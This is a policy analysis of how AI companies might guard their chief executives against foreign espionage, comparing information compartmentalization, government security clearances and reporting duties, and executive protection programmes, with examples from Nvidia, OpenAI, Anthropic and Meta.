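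Even technical secrets are harder to keep from her than the table suggests, because some of the best ones are very short. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their workshop participants thought that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A chief executive who asks why the new model is so much better may hear the secret in a one-sentence answer. She may also learn that her researchers gave up on an approach after six months, and a rival who overhears this can avoid repeating their work.

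At level 5, people in the most sensitive compartments work in only one of them, so a chief executive who followed that rule could oversee at most one project closely. More realistically, she would belong to no compartment and receive a summary from each. Even if each summary were harmless on its own, together they would show where the whole company was heading.

The company's own AI tools may undo this compartmentalization. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal assistants with broad access can reveal compartmentalized information to people who should not have it. If the chief executive's assistant can search every project, there is little point in withholding a document from her.

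Somebody must also decide what a leader may not see, and that person probably works for her, so she can overrule them. A founder who used to run the research may already know most of the secrets. And a leader who hears too little about the company's weaknesses may underestimate how much security it needs.

Withholding information from a leader works better when it limits how long she has it. She may need the full list of security exceptions for an hour before a budget meeting, but not on her phone for the rest of the year. If she reads it in the office and hands it back, a thief who gets into her phone that weekend will not find it, though she will still remember the worst items.

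### What these controls leave unprotected

A company could keep its weights on guarded servers, limit its technical insights to the staff who need them, and keep all technical secrets from its chief executive. She would still know what the company wanted from each government it dealt with, and she could still commit it to a partnership.

In 2004, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, Australian intelligence agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and planted listening devices in the cabinet room. The two countries were negotiating an oil treaty worth billions of dollars, and the agents wanted to learn East Timor's negotiating position. No control on technical data would have protected it. The targets were ministers, so the case does not show how often states spy on companies, but an AI company bargaining with a foreign government over land and electricity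 has similar secrets to protect.

Data controls protect even less against influence, because encryption and codewords will not keep out a foreign fund's engineers if a leader has agreed to let them in.

People who would protect engineers and systems first can answer that these losses are smaller. A company that overpays for electricity loses money but can bargain harder next time, whereas it can't get stolen weights back. This is a good reason to protect weights first, but it doesn't settle how to spend the next million dollars on security.

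Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing the weights would cost a company 1,000 units and losing a leader's secrets would cost it 50. The company has already spent heavily on protecting the weights, so another million dollars cuts the chance of losing them only from 10 to 9 percent, which reduces the expected loss by 10 units. It has spent nothing on protecting the leader, and the same million cuts the chance of losing her secrets from 60 to 30 percent, which reduces the expected loss by 15 units. The company should therefore spend the million on protecting the leader, even though her secrets are worth much less than the weights. If it kept its weights on laptops, the money would probably be better spent on protecting the weights.

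### Evidence that would settle it

A count of known state operations against AI companies, sorted by the role of the person targeted, would be better evidence than either side has offered. The ratings in RAND's 2026 report record what experts think attackers could do, rather than known operations. The Ding and Ghandali prosecutions cannot substitute for a count either, because nobody has proved that a state was behind the conduct in either case.

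Such a count would need careful reading, because a company has many more engineers than leaders. If a company had 2,000 engineers and 10 leaders, and states had targeted 20 of the engineers and 2 of the leaders, engineers would account for most of the operations, but a leader would have been 20 times as likely as an engineer to be a target.

The count would also have to record separately whom an intelligence service approached and whose information it wanted. If a service recruited an engineer to bug an executive meeting, a table with a single column for the target's role would list an engineer, even though the service wanted to know what the leaders said.

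Changes in who is targeted over time might be more revealing than total numbers of espionage attempts. If states mainly want weights and code, companies that restrict access to them should see more attempts against the engineers who still have it. If states want a leader's plans for their own sake, they should keep pursuing those plans however well the company guards its weights.

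## The view that leaders should be vetted by government

People who want the government to vet leaders see the main danger as a foreign government that has leverage over a chief executive and can influence her decisions. Telling her less reduces what she can give away, but it doesn't prevent that influence. They add that her own company is badly placed to discover it. Vetting would also oblige her to report foreign contacts and travel, and allow officials to show her classified warnings.

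### Debts, relatives and secrets

Even a very rich leader can be financially vulnerable. Suppose a founder has shares worth $2 billion and has borrowed $300 million against them from a bank that a foreign state controls. If the shares fall sharply, the bank can choose whether to demand repayment, and she will be grateful if it doesn't. If a leader has a parent or sibling living abroad, the government there can similarly choose between favours and threats.

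Supporters of vetting want leaders to disclose early any private conduct that could be used to blackmail them, because this kind of blackmail depends on secrecy. An affair is useless for blackmail once the leader's spouse and board know about it. It is less useful even if only a government security office knows, because the leader then has someone to call when the blackmailer makes contact.

Supporters of government vetting gained an example in autumn 2026 from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that buys many of Nvidia's chips. On 8 November, Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her, according to *November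 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). China has denied the espionage allegations. Nvidia and Megaspeed have denied wrongdoing, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers demand details on Nvidia amid Jensen Huang scandal*.

### Investigating one's own chief executive

Nvidia's board opened an inquiry on the day Huang acknowledged the affair, and said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. Two days later its independent members hired a former acting US attorney and his law firm to investigate, according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Seek Closed-Door Briefing From Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang resigned on 12 November, after the Times reported an alleged second affair, with an Nvidia executive. The board was reportedly preparing to remove him. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back,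 but it had brought him back by 23 November, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors.

A board can therefore investigate its chief executive, at least after a newspaper has published the story. In the ten days between the first report and the inquiry, Huang was still publicly defending his dealings with Megaspeed as normal. Supporters of vetting can fairly ask whether the directors would ever have looked into his private life without the press coverage.

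The reinstatement is more awkward for them. The officials who would judge a leader's trustworthiness work for the president, who in this case wanted a particular person to run the company. A clearance decision follows a written procedure, unlike a president's appeal to the directors, but the procedure might not withstand that much pressure.

Supporters have a stronger argument about access to information. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pressed by US lawmakers for closed-door briefing* relays the Times' report that the US government had kept the Megaspeed executive under surveillance. A law firm working for a board could not have read the surveillance files. Nvidia's spokesperson said the company was confident that if the government considered anyone a threat to American industry, "it would let us know". A security clearance would make it easier for officials to tell a leader about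 such a threat, but would not oblige them to.

### How a clearance works

The US rules for companies are in title 32, part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations, published online as the eCFR. The process for a company leader has six steps.

1. A government office or an already cleared contractor sponsors the company. Under eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply on its own behalf. It must need classified information to meet a legitimate requirement of the US or a foreign government.
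2. The leader completes lengthy government forms and gives her fingerprints. She may also have to take a polygraph test, and false statements can in some cases have legal consequences, as Gekker and colleagues note.
3. Investigators examine her finances, foreign contacts and travel, substance use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. An official at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) said that AI can cut parts of the vetting process from months to hours, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*.
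4. Officials adjudicate, which means deciding from all this whether she is trustworthy and whether a foreign service could exploit her. If they approve her, she may receive information up to a certain level. The levels depend on the harm that disclosure could do: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.
5. Continuous vetting begins. eCFR's *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions* calls it continuous evaluation and describes automated checks of records that supplement periodic reinvestigations.
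6. She starts reporting events in her own life to the government.

A leader who passes vetting may read a piece of classified information only if she has also signed a nondisclosure agreement and needs it for classified work.

### What a cleared leader must report

The reporting duties come from Directive 3 of the Security Executive Agent, the official who sets personnel security rules for the executive branch. The directive took effect in June 2017, and its duties increase with the level of clearance.

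| Clearance | Examples of what the holder must report |
|---|---|
| Any level | Private foreign travel, normally for approval in advance; private contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service; continuing ties of affection, obligation or intimacy with foreign nationals |
| Confidential or Secret | All of the above, plus arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, foreign passports, and attempts to extract classified information by blackmail or enticement |
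| Top Secret | All of the above, plus direct involvement in foreign business, foreign bank accounts and property, marriage, and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more |

A cleared leader having an affair with a foreign national would therefore have to report it, even if no one suspected her partner of spying. She would not have to report casual public contact, such as a chat with a stranger at a conference.

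The directive suits chief executives less well than engineers. The $10,000 threshold is reasonable for someone on a salary, but a chief executive who sells shares every few months will routinely exceed it, so its effect depends almost entirely on what counts as unusual. The duty to report attempts to extract information covers only classified information and other information that the law specifically forbids her to disclose, so it may not apply to a new friend who keeps asking when the next model will be ready.

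Business trips are a bigger problem. The directive requires approval for unofficial travel and lets each agency set its own rules for travel and contacts that are part of a person's official duties. It doesn't say whether a chief executive's trip abroad to raise money from a state-owned fund is official. If the trip is official, she may have to report little, although many of her riskiest relationships are with business contacts. If it is unofficial, an agency could refuse permission on security grounds and in effect stop the deal.

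The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) extended these duties to contractors' cleared staff, a workforce that DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* puts at more than a million people at 12,000 sites. The department acknowledged that thousands of individual travel reports would be a burden and gave contractors until 24 August 2022 to start reporting travel, according to DCSA's *SEAD3 Reporting Desktop Aid for Cleared Industry*. If ten AI companies each put forward 20 leaders, the system would have another 200 people to vet. It could probably absorb them easily, so capacity is a weak reason to leave them out.

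### Which leaders need a clearance

Part 117 uses the term key management personnel for the people who control a company with classified contracts. Those in three posts always need a clearance at the same level as the company's own: the senior management official, an employee with ultimate authority over the site's operations; the facility security officer, who supervises day-to-day security; and the official who runs the insider threat programme. One employee may hold more than one of these posts.

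eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* also puts on the list anyone who holds a majority of the stock or can influence the company's management, directly or indirectly. The government agency overseeing the company then has a choice. It can require these people to get clearances, or it can let the board exclude them from classified information by a formal resolution.

The table applies the rule to an invented AI company with one classified contract.

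| Person | Clearance |
|---|---|
| Chief executive who is the senior management official | Required |
| Head of security who is the facility security officer | Required |
| Retired founder who still owns most of the stock | Required, or excluded by the board if the agency agrees |
| Outside director with a say in strategy | Required, or excluded by the board if the agency agrees |
| Engineer who can copy the weights but does no classified work | Not required |

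The resolution has set wording, in which the board declares that the person will not need or have access to classified information and can be "effectively and formally excluded" from it. The board must also declare that the person's position would not enable them to harm the company's policies or practices "in the performance of classified contracts". A variant lets the board exclude someone from, for example, Top Secret information while they keep a Secret clearance. The board sends the agency a copy of the resolution.

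A board probably could not honestly make the second declaration about a dominant founder who appointed most of its members. But the declaration covers only classified contracts, so the resolution could be accurate even if the excluded founder controlled the training budget, the security exceptions and the company's dealings with foreign investors.

A chief executive may also avoid vetting if the company does its classified work in a subsidiary, because the subsidiary's president could then be the senior management official. The agency processes the two companies separately and decides whether the parent also needs a clearance. A new chief executive can also start work before officials have finished vetting her if the board temporarily excludes her and a cleared employee covers her security duties.

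The nuclear industry has a similar rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 95.18 Key personnel* requires the senior management official and the facility security officer to have clearances at all times. Other key managers must either get a clearance or be formally excluded.

Where a chief executive needs a clearance, losing it has serious consequences for the company. To stay eligible for access to classified information, the company must have a senior management official who is also eligible. If she fails vetting, the company must find someone else for that role or risk its classified contracts. A company that depends on those contracts would probably replace her, while one that earns 1 percent of its revenue from them might give them up.

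### Influence that no rule covers

All of these duties depend on access to classified information, which part 117 defines as information that officials have formally determined needs protection under an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act. Being valuable or dangerous does not make a company's model weights classified. The engineer in the last row of the table does not need a clearance to copy them, nor does the chief executive need one to decide how well the company guards them.

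Even the insider threat programme that the rules require covers harm to a company's own information only to the extent that the harm affects the company's obligation to protect classified information.

Whether a leader is vetted can therefore depend on who her company's customers are. The Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies in 2025. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). If such deals require classified access, some leaders will already have clearances. When a company no longer needs classified access, the agency can end its clearance, which removes the reason for vetting its leaders even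 though foreign intelligence services would be no less interested in them.

In the US, Directive 3 also covers people who do not see classified information if they hold a "sensitive position", meaning one whose holder could materially harm national security. Supporters of vetting make a similar argument about AI leaders. However, the position must be "within or in support of an agency", a condition that the head of a private company selling chatbots to the public would be unlikely to meet. Congress could adopt the same test for AI companies without that condition, but it would have to decide how much influence is enough. An investor whom the chief executive telephones before every big decision is harder to identify than a majority shareholder.

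A narrower option needs no classified contract. Under a programme to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids, the Department of Homeland Security can share classified information with companies and individuals it selects. Directive 3 extends the reporting duties to people at private companies who receive classified information this way. If the department included AI companies, their leaders could take on the duties and receive the warnings. But joining would be voluntary, and leaders with something to hide would have the most reason to decline.

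### Vetting run by the company

Companies could also do some of this vetting themselves. Gekker and colleagues describe two ways to adapt government vetting to AI companies. The government could extend the clearance process to researchers in sensitive jobs, or support tailored investigations that use parts of the process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. They also suggest internal systems that use a person's vetting to determine which weights, code and documents they may access. The experts they consulted ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities.

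Their agenda's two main examples of the threat are North Korean workers who used stolen identities to get American IT jobs, and Linwei Ding, whose espionage convictions a judge has since overturned. A thorough identity check might have kept the North Koreans out, but it would probably not have stopped Ding, who began uploading files about three years after joining Google.

The difference between these cases matches a distinction in *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on lessons from personnel security for people who deal with untrustworthy AI systems. The paper separates measures that an organisation takes before trusting someone, such as checking identity, criminal records and work history, from measures it takes afterwards, such as monitoring, confidential reporting channels and "aftercare". Governance and culture support both. Most known insiders turned against their organisation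 after joining it, although Martin and Mercer warn that the best spies may never be found, so the known cases may not be typical.

If leaders follow the same pattern, what the company does after appointing a leader matters more than the check beforehand. Founders may never have been checked, because nobody hired them. Gekker and colleagues propose repeating vetting periodically and whenever an employee's access to sensitive information, or control over it, changes significantly. "Control" could cover a chief executive who has given up her access to the weights but still approves security exceptions.

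A company that wanted to include its leaders in vetting could do so through their contracts. The chief executive's contract could require reports of foreign loans, private trips and close friendships with foreigners to an outside investigator, who would answer to the independent directors. Nvidia's board used a similar arrangement for its inquiry, but only after the story was public. The investigator could not search intelligence files, and the penalty for lying would usually be dismissal rather than prosecution. The company would also need legal advice, since it is unclear how far an employer may go. Gekker and colleagues say that extending clearance rules into private employment would require clearer legal authority.

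### Proposals in autumn 2026

The allegations at Nvidia do not seem to have led to an official proposal to vet the leaders of AI companies. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the closest bill, S. 5601, on 29 September, before the allegations. It would cover companies that have or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and that either spend at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that does. According to The Vanguard USA, these companies would have to report their policies on personnel vetting and insider threats, and recertify the information at least every 90 days.

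As described there, the bill would require companies to disclose how they vet people but wouldn't require them to vet anyone in particular. A company could comply by reporting that it checks its engineers every six months and never checks its executives. The Pentagon would at least know this and could consider it when awarding contracts.

Congress reacted to the Nvidia allegations mainly by asking questions. Phifer (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO called in by lawmakers over ties to alleged Chinese spy* that lawmakers wanted to know how the company protects itself from foreign adversaries. In a letter dated 4 November, three House committee chairmen had asked Huang for a closed-door briefing. Banks and Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the Commerce Department to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licences to export chips to China and to conduct a full national security review of the company. Lau and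 colleagues describe the legislative effort that followed as an attempt to restrict chip exports.

Another bill, the American AI Security Act of 10 November, would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It is aimed at what models can do, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, not at the people in charge of the models.

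More may follow in 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. A congressional aide told Nextgov/FCW that some members expect to examine the counterintelligence risks to AI companies, The Vanguard USA reports. But *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that the new majorities will press for bills on data centres, model safety, cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security. A vetting measure would have to compete with these bills for attention, and it does not yet have a sponsor.

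### Targets and suspects

A leader pursued by a foreign intelligence service has done nothing wrong, so it can seem perverse to respond by going through her bank accounts. The objection is partly about dignity and partly practical, since a leader who feels accused may stop talking to the people trying to help her.

Supporters of vetting answer that routine checks accuse nobody. More than a million contractor employees have clearances, and people don't suspect them of spying because of it, since everyone in the same position is vetted. Waiting for a reason to vet a chief executive makes the stigma worse, because the first inquiry then comes with a scandal. Even then, investigators can treat someone as a target of espionage without accusing them of anything. Nvidia's board called Huang the target of a foreign intelligence effort when it opened its inquiry, and the House chairmen alleged no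 wrongdoing by him in their letter.

Directive 3 begins by telling cleared people to be aware of foreign intelligence operations "directed against them". *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, has travellers receive a security briefing before they go abroad. A leader who experienced vetting mostly as this kind of advice would have little reason to resent it.

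The practical side of the objection is harder to answer. Suppose a chief executive realises that a friend of two years has been asking too many questions about her company. If she says nothing and officials find out, she can lose her clearance for failing to report the friendship. If she reports it, officials will assess whether the friendship threatens national security and may act on what they find. An engineer in that position might lose a project, but she could lose the company she founded, so the duty to report depends on her honesty when she has the most to lose by being honest.

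The directive also requires other cleared employees to report her if they see unexplained wealth, excessive debt or an unwillingness to follow security rules. They can call government hotlines that are meant to protect them from reprisal. An employee with doubts about the chief executive of an ordinary company has less recourse. But the assistant who books her dinners may have no clearance and may not know about the hotlines.

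An agency could make honesty less risky for a leader by counting a prompt report in her favour. It could also give her a counterintelligence officer to call who has no part in deciding whether she keeps her clearance. She would still have to believe that what she told the officer would not reach the people who do decide.

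## The view that leaders should be protected, not vetted

People who would protect leaders instead of vetting them think most attacks on leaders exploit exposure, not disloyalty. An outsider can reach a leader through the rooms she talks in, her home and family, her assistants, and her phone and laptop, even if she has done nothing wrong. They would spend the money on protecting these. They also want a leader to be able to call her security team about an over-curious friend without risking her job, just as she can about a stranger at her gate.

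The best example for this view is the recorder hidden in a conference room at OpenAI. Nobody has accused the executives who met there of disloyalty. Even if the government had vetted and approved all of them, whoever hid the recorder would have heard the same conversations.

Protection is also easier to start than vetting. A company can search rooms and hire guards without a classified contract or a change in the law. It can also protect a leader's spouse or children, whom officials would have little reason to vet.

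A company can prevent some of the debts that worry supporters of vetting without investigating anyone. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic forbids its executives to pledge company shares as security for loans. An executive who obeys this rule cannot owe a foreign state's bank $300 million against her shares. She could still borrow against her house, and someone has to notice if she breaks the rule.

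The claim about "most" attacks is the weak point in the case, because nobody has published a count of attacks on AI leaders by method. Known cases may also underrepresent leaders who have secretly changed sides, since they are harder to find than a hidden recorder.

### How a protection programme works

A protection programme starts with a threat assessment, in which specialists work out who might want to harm the leader or spy on her, and how. Meta (2026) told shareholders in its annual proxy statement that a board committee reviews chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's security at least once a year, and that every assessment so far had found specific threats to his safety. A yearly review may be enough for threats from people who hate the company, but it is probably too slow for espionage, because what a leader knows, and which governments want to know it, can change with each negotiation.

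The programme then covers her home and family. Meta, for example, pays for guards at Zuckerberg's residences and on his personal trips, and for security equipment in his homes. Guards and cameras can stop an intruder, but to stop a spy the company also has to consider the cleaners, tutors and builders who are invited in and may be there while she takes a confidential call.

Family members need advice as well as guards. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes a scenario that OpenAI has used to train its staff, in which a spy with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about their work. A chief executive's husband would be an easier target, because he may know when she is travelling and has probably never had the training.

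Specialists also search rooms for hidden devices. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it would start doing this, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. Searchers can find a device that transmits sound by picking up its radio signal. If a recorder only stores sound, there is no signal to pick up, so they have to look for it by hand or use a detector that reacts to electronic components. Such a detector is of little use beside a television, which is full of components, so somebody has to look behind the television.

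How often a team searches for recorders also matters. Suppose a recorder stays in a room for three days at a time, roughly as long as the one at OpenAI was allegedly there. A team that never misses a device and searches once a month, on an unpredictable day, has about a one in ten chance of catching it each time. Weekly searches raise the chance to three in seven. For the most sensitive meetings, it would be better to search the room just beforehand and lock it until people arrive.

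Companies can make it harder to know where to put a recorder by controlling leaders' calendars and meeting rooms. A leader's calendar can show most colleagues only that she is busy, and her assistant can pick the room an hour before the meeting. These measures might have helped at OpenAI if, as prosecutors allege, the engineer looked up which rooms executives used. They would also inconvenience everyone with a legitimate reason to find her.

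The programme also deals with people who pretend to be the leader. The security team watches for fake profiles in her name and for new web addresses that look like the company's own. This monitoring will not catch a message sent from her real account after someone has taken it over, so her staff also need a rule for unusual requests. For example, an assistant who gets an urgent request for the board papers calls her on a number he already has, which only works if she never scolds him for checking.

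Finally, the leader has a named contact to call, at any hour, about anything that seems odd. This person should know how intelligence services operate and have no say in her pay or her future at the company. Her assistant and family should have the number too, since they may notice something before she does. The contact can also arrange more technical help, such as hardening her phone or preparing her for a trip abroad.

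### Measures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

The Financial Times described several companies' defences against state espionage on 24 November 2026, citing a person familiar with each company's plans. Constantin (2026) summarised that account in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Aristedes Mahairas, its head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency. Turnstiles and "tented spaces" separate parts of its offices. OpenAI uses "tenting" to mean limiting who may see sensitive information and where they may discuss it. Private meeting rooms are in a different area from public ones and have different access rules.

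Some of these defences were in place before the recorder incident. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, described tenting and fingerprint scanners at OpenAI in 2025. If prosecutors are right, an engineer got a recorder into an executive conference room even though the company already had the scanners and the FBI veteran. It is unclear whether that room had a scanner. The company found the recorder, so its protection did catch the problem, though late.

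Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council whose members include Roy Blunt, a former senator, and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. It also announced an executive risk council, an in-house security team and a scheme to reward employees for reporting risks, according to NBC Los Angeles.

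Meta's laboratory for its most advanced AI is in a building that other staff cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Most of these measures protect the company from its own employees, and its leaders benefit indirectly. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly. Protecting a leader without vetting her therefore still involves vetting other people. The most important people to vet are probably those closest to her, such as the assistant who reads her email and the driver who hears her calls.

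Of these rules, Constantin describes only Meta's as restricting senior leaders themselves. It is closer to limiting what leaders learn than to protecting them. A senior vice-president who needs approval to visit cannot bring a foreign investor past the researchers' screens on a whim. Whether the rule works depends on who gives the approval and whether they ever refuse.

### What companies disclose about threats and costs

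Anthropic published its filing for a share offering on 26 October 2026. In it, the company said it had experienced threats to employees' safety and "attempts to obtain confidential information through physical or digital means", as Lin (2026) reported in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*. It also said that people using false identities had targeted it by applying for jobs, and warned that outsiders could pressure its employees to share secrets. Anthropic says the threats, the attempts to get information and the false applications have already happened, whereas companies about to sell shares also routinely list everything that might go wrong, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out. Anthropic did not say who was responsible or whether any of the attempts succeeded.

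The filing also gives the cost of protecting Anthropic's leaders, and Dina (2026) checked the following figures against it in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*. In 2025 Anthropic spent $2,745,874 on personal security for chief executive Dario Amodei, more than four times his salary, and $1,293,629 on his sister Daniela, the company's president. Another $97,055 went on Dario's personal flights, which his security programme requires him to take by private jet. A security firm had studied the risks to both of them, and the board concluded that their jobs created "heightened security concerns". The measures included guards, home surveillance and cars with drivers. Anthropic began providing security for its finance chief, Krishna Rao, in 2026 but has not disclosed the cost.

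The table compares these figures with those of other large technology companies. The Nvidia, Apple and Amazon figures come from Fortune (2025) and are a year older.

| Leader | Year | Disclosed cost of personal security |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2025 | About $22.5 million, or $25.1 million with private flights |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 2024 | $3.5 million |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | $2.7 million, or $2.8 million with private flights |
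| Jeff Bezos, former chief executive of Amazon | 2024 | $1.6 million |
| Tim Cook, Apple | 2024 | $1.4 million |
| Daniela Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | $1.3 million |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | 2024 | $1.1 million |

Of Zuckerberg's total, $14 million is an allowance that he must spend on security for himself and his family.

Spending on executive protection seems to depend more on a leader's fame than on the secrets they know. Amazon spent more on Bezos than on Jassy, who had replaced him as chief executive and presumably knew more about the company's current plans. Meta justifies Zuckerberg's security programme by citing threats to his safety and saying that people who dislike the company often transfer that feeling to him, reasons that have little to do with foreign intelligence services.

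The figures also leave out much of what a company would spend to stop a spy. Meta discloses these costs because it reports them as part of Zuckerberg's pay, and they cover his homes and personal travel. Searching an office for recorders is presumably an ordinary business expense, as is a former CIA officer's salary, so neither would appear in the figures. An outsider therefore could not tell from them whether a company spends more on guarding its chief executive's house or on keeping her conversations secret.

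### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Much of the recent alarm about leaders' safety is about violence. After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, the accused man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), police found him with kerosene, a lighter and a document that called for killing AI chief executives and investors and listed supposed addresses for several of them. He has pleaded not guilty.

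A good protection programme has to deal with people like this, and many of them give some warning. Days after the attack, a man followed an employee through the door of Anthropic's San Francisco office and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". In August, a user of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, claimed in a chat to have bought a rifle and to have Dario Amodei in his sights. Anthropic reported him to the police, and he later said he had been joking. Liferaft, a company that tracks such threats and so has a commercial interest in the problem, counted a sevenfold rise in online threats against AI executives and data centres between late February and May 2026.

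A spy gives no such warning, so guarding a leader against espionage takes different skills.

| | Violence | Espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to worry about | A stranger trying to get close | A guest, employee or contractor with a reason to be there |
| Warning signs | Threats, weapons, someone waiting outside | Odd questions, interest in her calendar, unexplained generosity |
| Who can help | Guards, drivers, medics | Device searchers, computer investigators, former counterintelligence officers |
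| How the company knows it failed | Someone is hurt or something is on fire | It may never know |

A guard who is excellent at protecting a leader from violence, such as an attack by a man with a bottle of petrol, may be no use at preventing espionage, because he has no reason to stop an engineer with a company badge and a bag.

Protection against violence can make espionage easier. A leader with a driver, guards and cameras at home has more people who know where she will be and more devices that someone could break into. The guards need her itinerary to do their job, so a foreign intelligence service that could not get it from her assistant might try the firm that employs them, where pay is lower and staff may change often.

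Protecting leaders from violence and protecting them from eavesdropping both depend on controlling who enters the building. The man who followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby wanted to make a threat, but someone carrying a recorder could have got in the same way. More secure doors would help against both. Beyond the entrance, though, doubling the number of guards in response to the attack on Altman would do almost nothing to prevent eavesdropping, even if it made a board feel much safer.

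### Relationships a leader hides

Critics of this approach can point to Nvidia, which spent $3.5 million on protecting Jensen Huang in 2024, up from $2.2 million the year before. Huang has acknowledged an affair with a woman who US intelligence officials reportedly concluded was a Chinese asset, which China denies. If the officials are right, the guards did not help, because guards let in the people a leader invites.

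Randy Watt, whose firm does security assessments for companies, told Mint that spies may be looking for business information and also for personal secrets they can use for blackmail. A leader with such a secret will try to hide it from her own security team.

Supporters of protection reply that vetting also depends largely on a leader reporting a romantic relationship, and that she may be more afraid of officials than of her own security adviser. Protection can make it less risky for her to tell someone, and it can limit the damage if she doesn't. If she keeps her papers at the office and her work phone out of the bedroom, a partner who is spying on her will find less to copy.

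Even if a leader isn't vetted, the people who guard her may learn about her private life. Suppose her driver takes her to the same flat every Thursday night. If he has to report this to the board, he is investigating her, and she will start taking taxis. If he keeps quiet, he knows about a relationship that the board doesn't. A company could instead have him tell her security adviser, who would raise it with her privately and go to the independent directors only if there were signs that a foreign government was involved.

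A private adviser, such as a board's law firm, may be unable to recognise those signs because it cannot read the government's surveillance files. Protection would then depend on a defensive briefing, in which a security service warns someone it believes is a target. Officials could give a leader without a security clearance a short warning without revealing how they know, but she might not believe a warning about someone she loves.

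The argument for protecting leaders instead of vetting them works for documents and devices, but not for what a leader says over dinner or agrees to do as a favour. Vetting at least gives officials the authority to ask a leader about her relationships, though she may lie.

### Leaders who refuse

Protection is tiring for a leader because it means guards at a child's birthday party and a colleague who wants to look inside her bag. She may decline the parts she dislikes, and her security staff can hardly insist because they work for her.

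Supporters answer that the board can insist. Meta says it requires Zuckerberg's security measures for the company's benefit, and Anthropic's programme requires Dario Amodei to use private jets. These examples are weak evidence of a board's authority, since few people object to a private jet. Requiring a leader to hand over her phone for inspection every month would be a better test. The leader may also have more power than the board. Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and controlling shareholder as well as its chief executive, so the board's requirements probably last only as long as he accepts them.

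A more independent board could apply the rules to the information instead of the person. For example, the list of security exceptions might open only on a company-managed computer in a room that the security team has searched. A chief executive who refused to give up her own laptop could keep it, but she would have to read the list on that computer.

Leaders can refuse vetting as well as protection. A founder who can overrule her board and decline bodyguards can also turn down a contract that would require her to have a security clearance.

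## Can cultivation of a leader be foreseen or stopped?

Cultivation of a leader is harder for a company to see than her refusal of guards or vetting, because it consists mostly of things she would enjoy anyway, such as introductions, dinners and offers of help. If the intelligence service is patient, nothing improper may happen for a year or more.

### How cultivation works

Services differ in their methods, but cultivation usually has five stages. The chief executive in this example is invented.

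1. The service chooses a target. It wants early news of American rules on exporting AI, and the chief executive is one of a few dozen people who hear it.
2. It studies her. From interviews, company filings and her friends' photographs, it learns that she has recently divorced, collects old maps and needs cheap electricity in Asia.
3. Someone gains her trust. A businesswoman with a real company and real electricity to sell meets her at a conference, and they have dinner whenever the chief executive is in Singapore.
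4. The friend asks small favours, such as an introduction to an official or a guess at whether a new rule will pass. A chief executive who has said yes three times will find it awkward to refuse the fourth.
5. The service collects information or influences her decisions. The friend passes on what she hears, or argues over many dinners that strict export rules would be a mistake. The chief executive may never learn that the service is involved.

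The leader does nothing a colleague could question until the fourth stage, and by then she likes the person asking her to do it. Her colleagues might notice the friendship earlier, but it looks like a business relationship because much of the contact is about business.

An intelligence service that discovers a leader's existing friendship or affair can also recruit the friend or lover, so it can skip the slowest part of the work, which is building the relationship.

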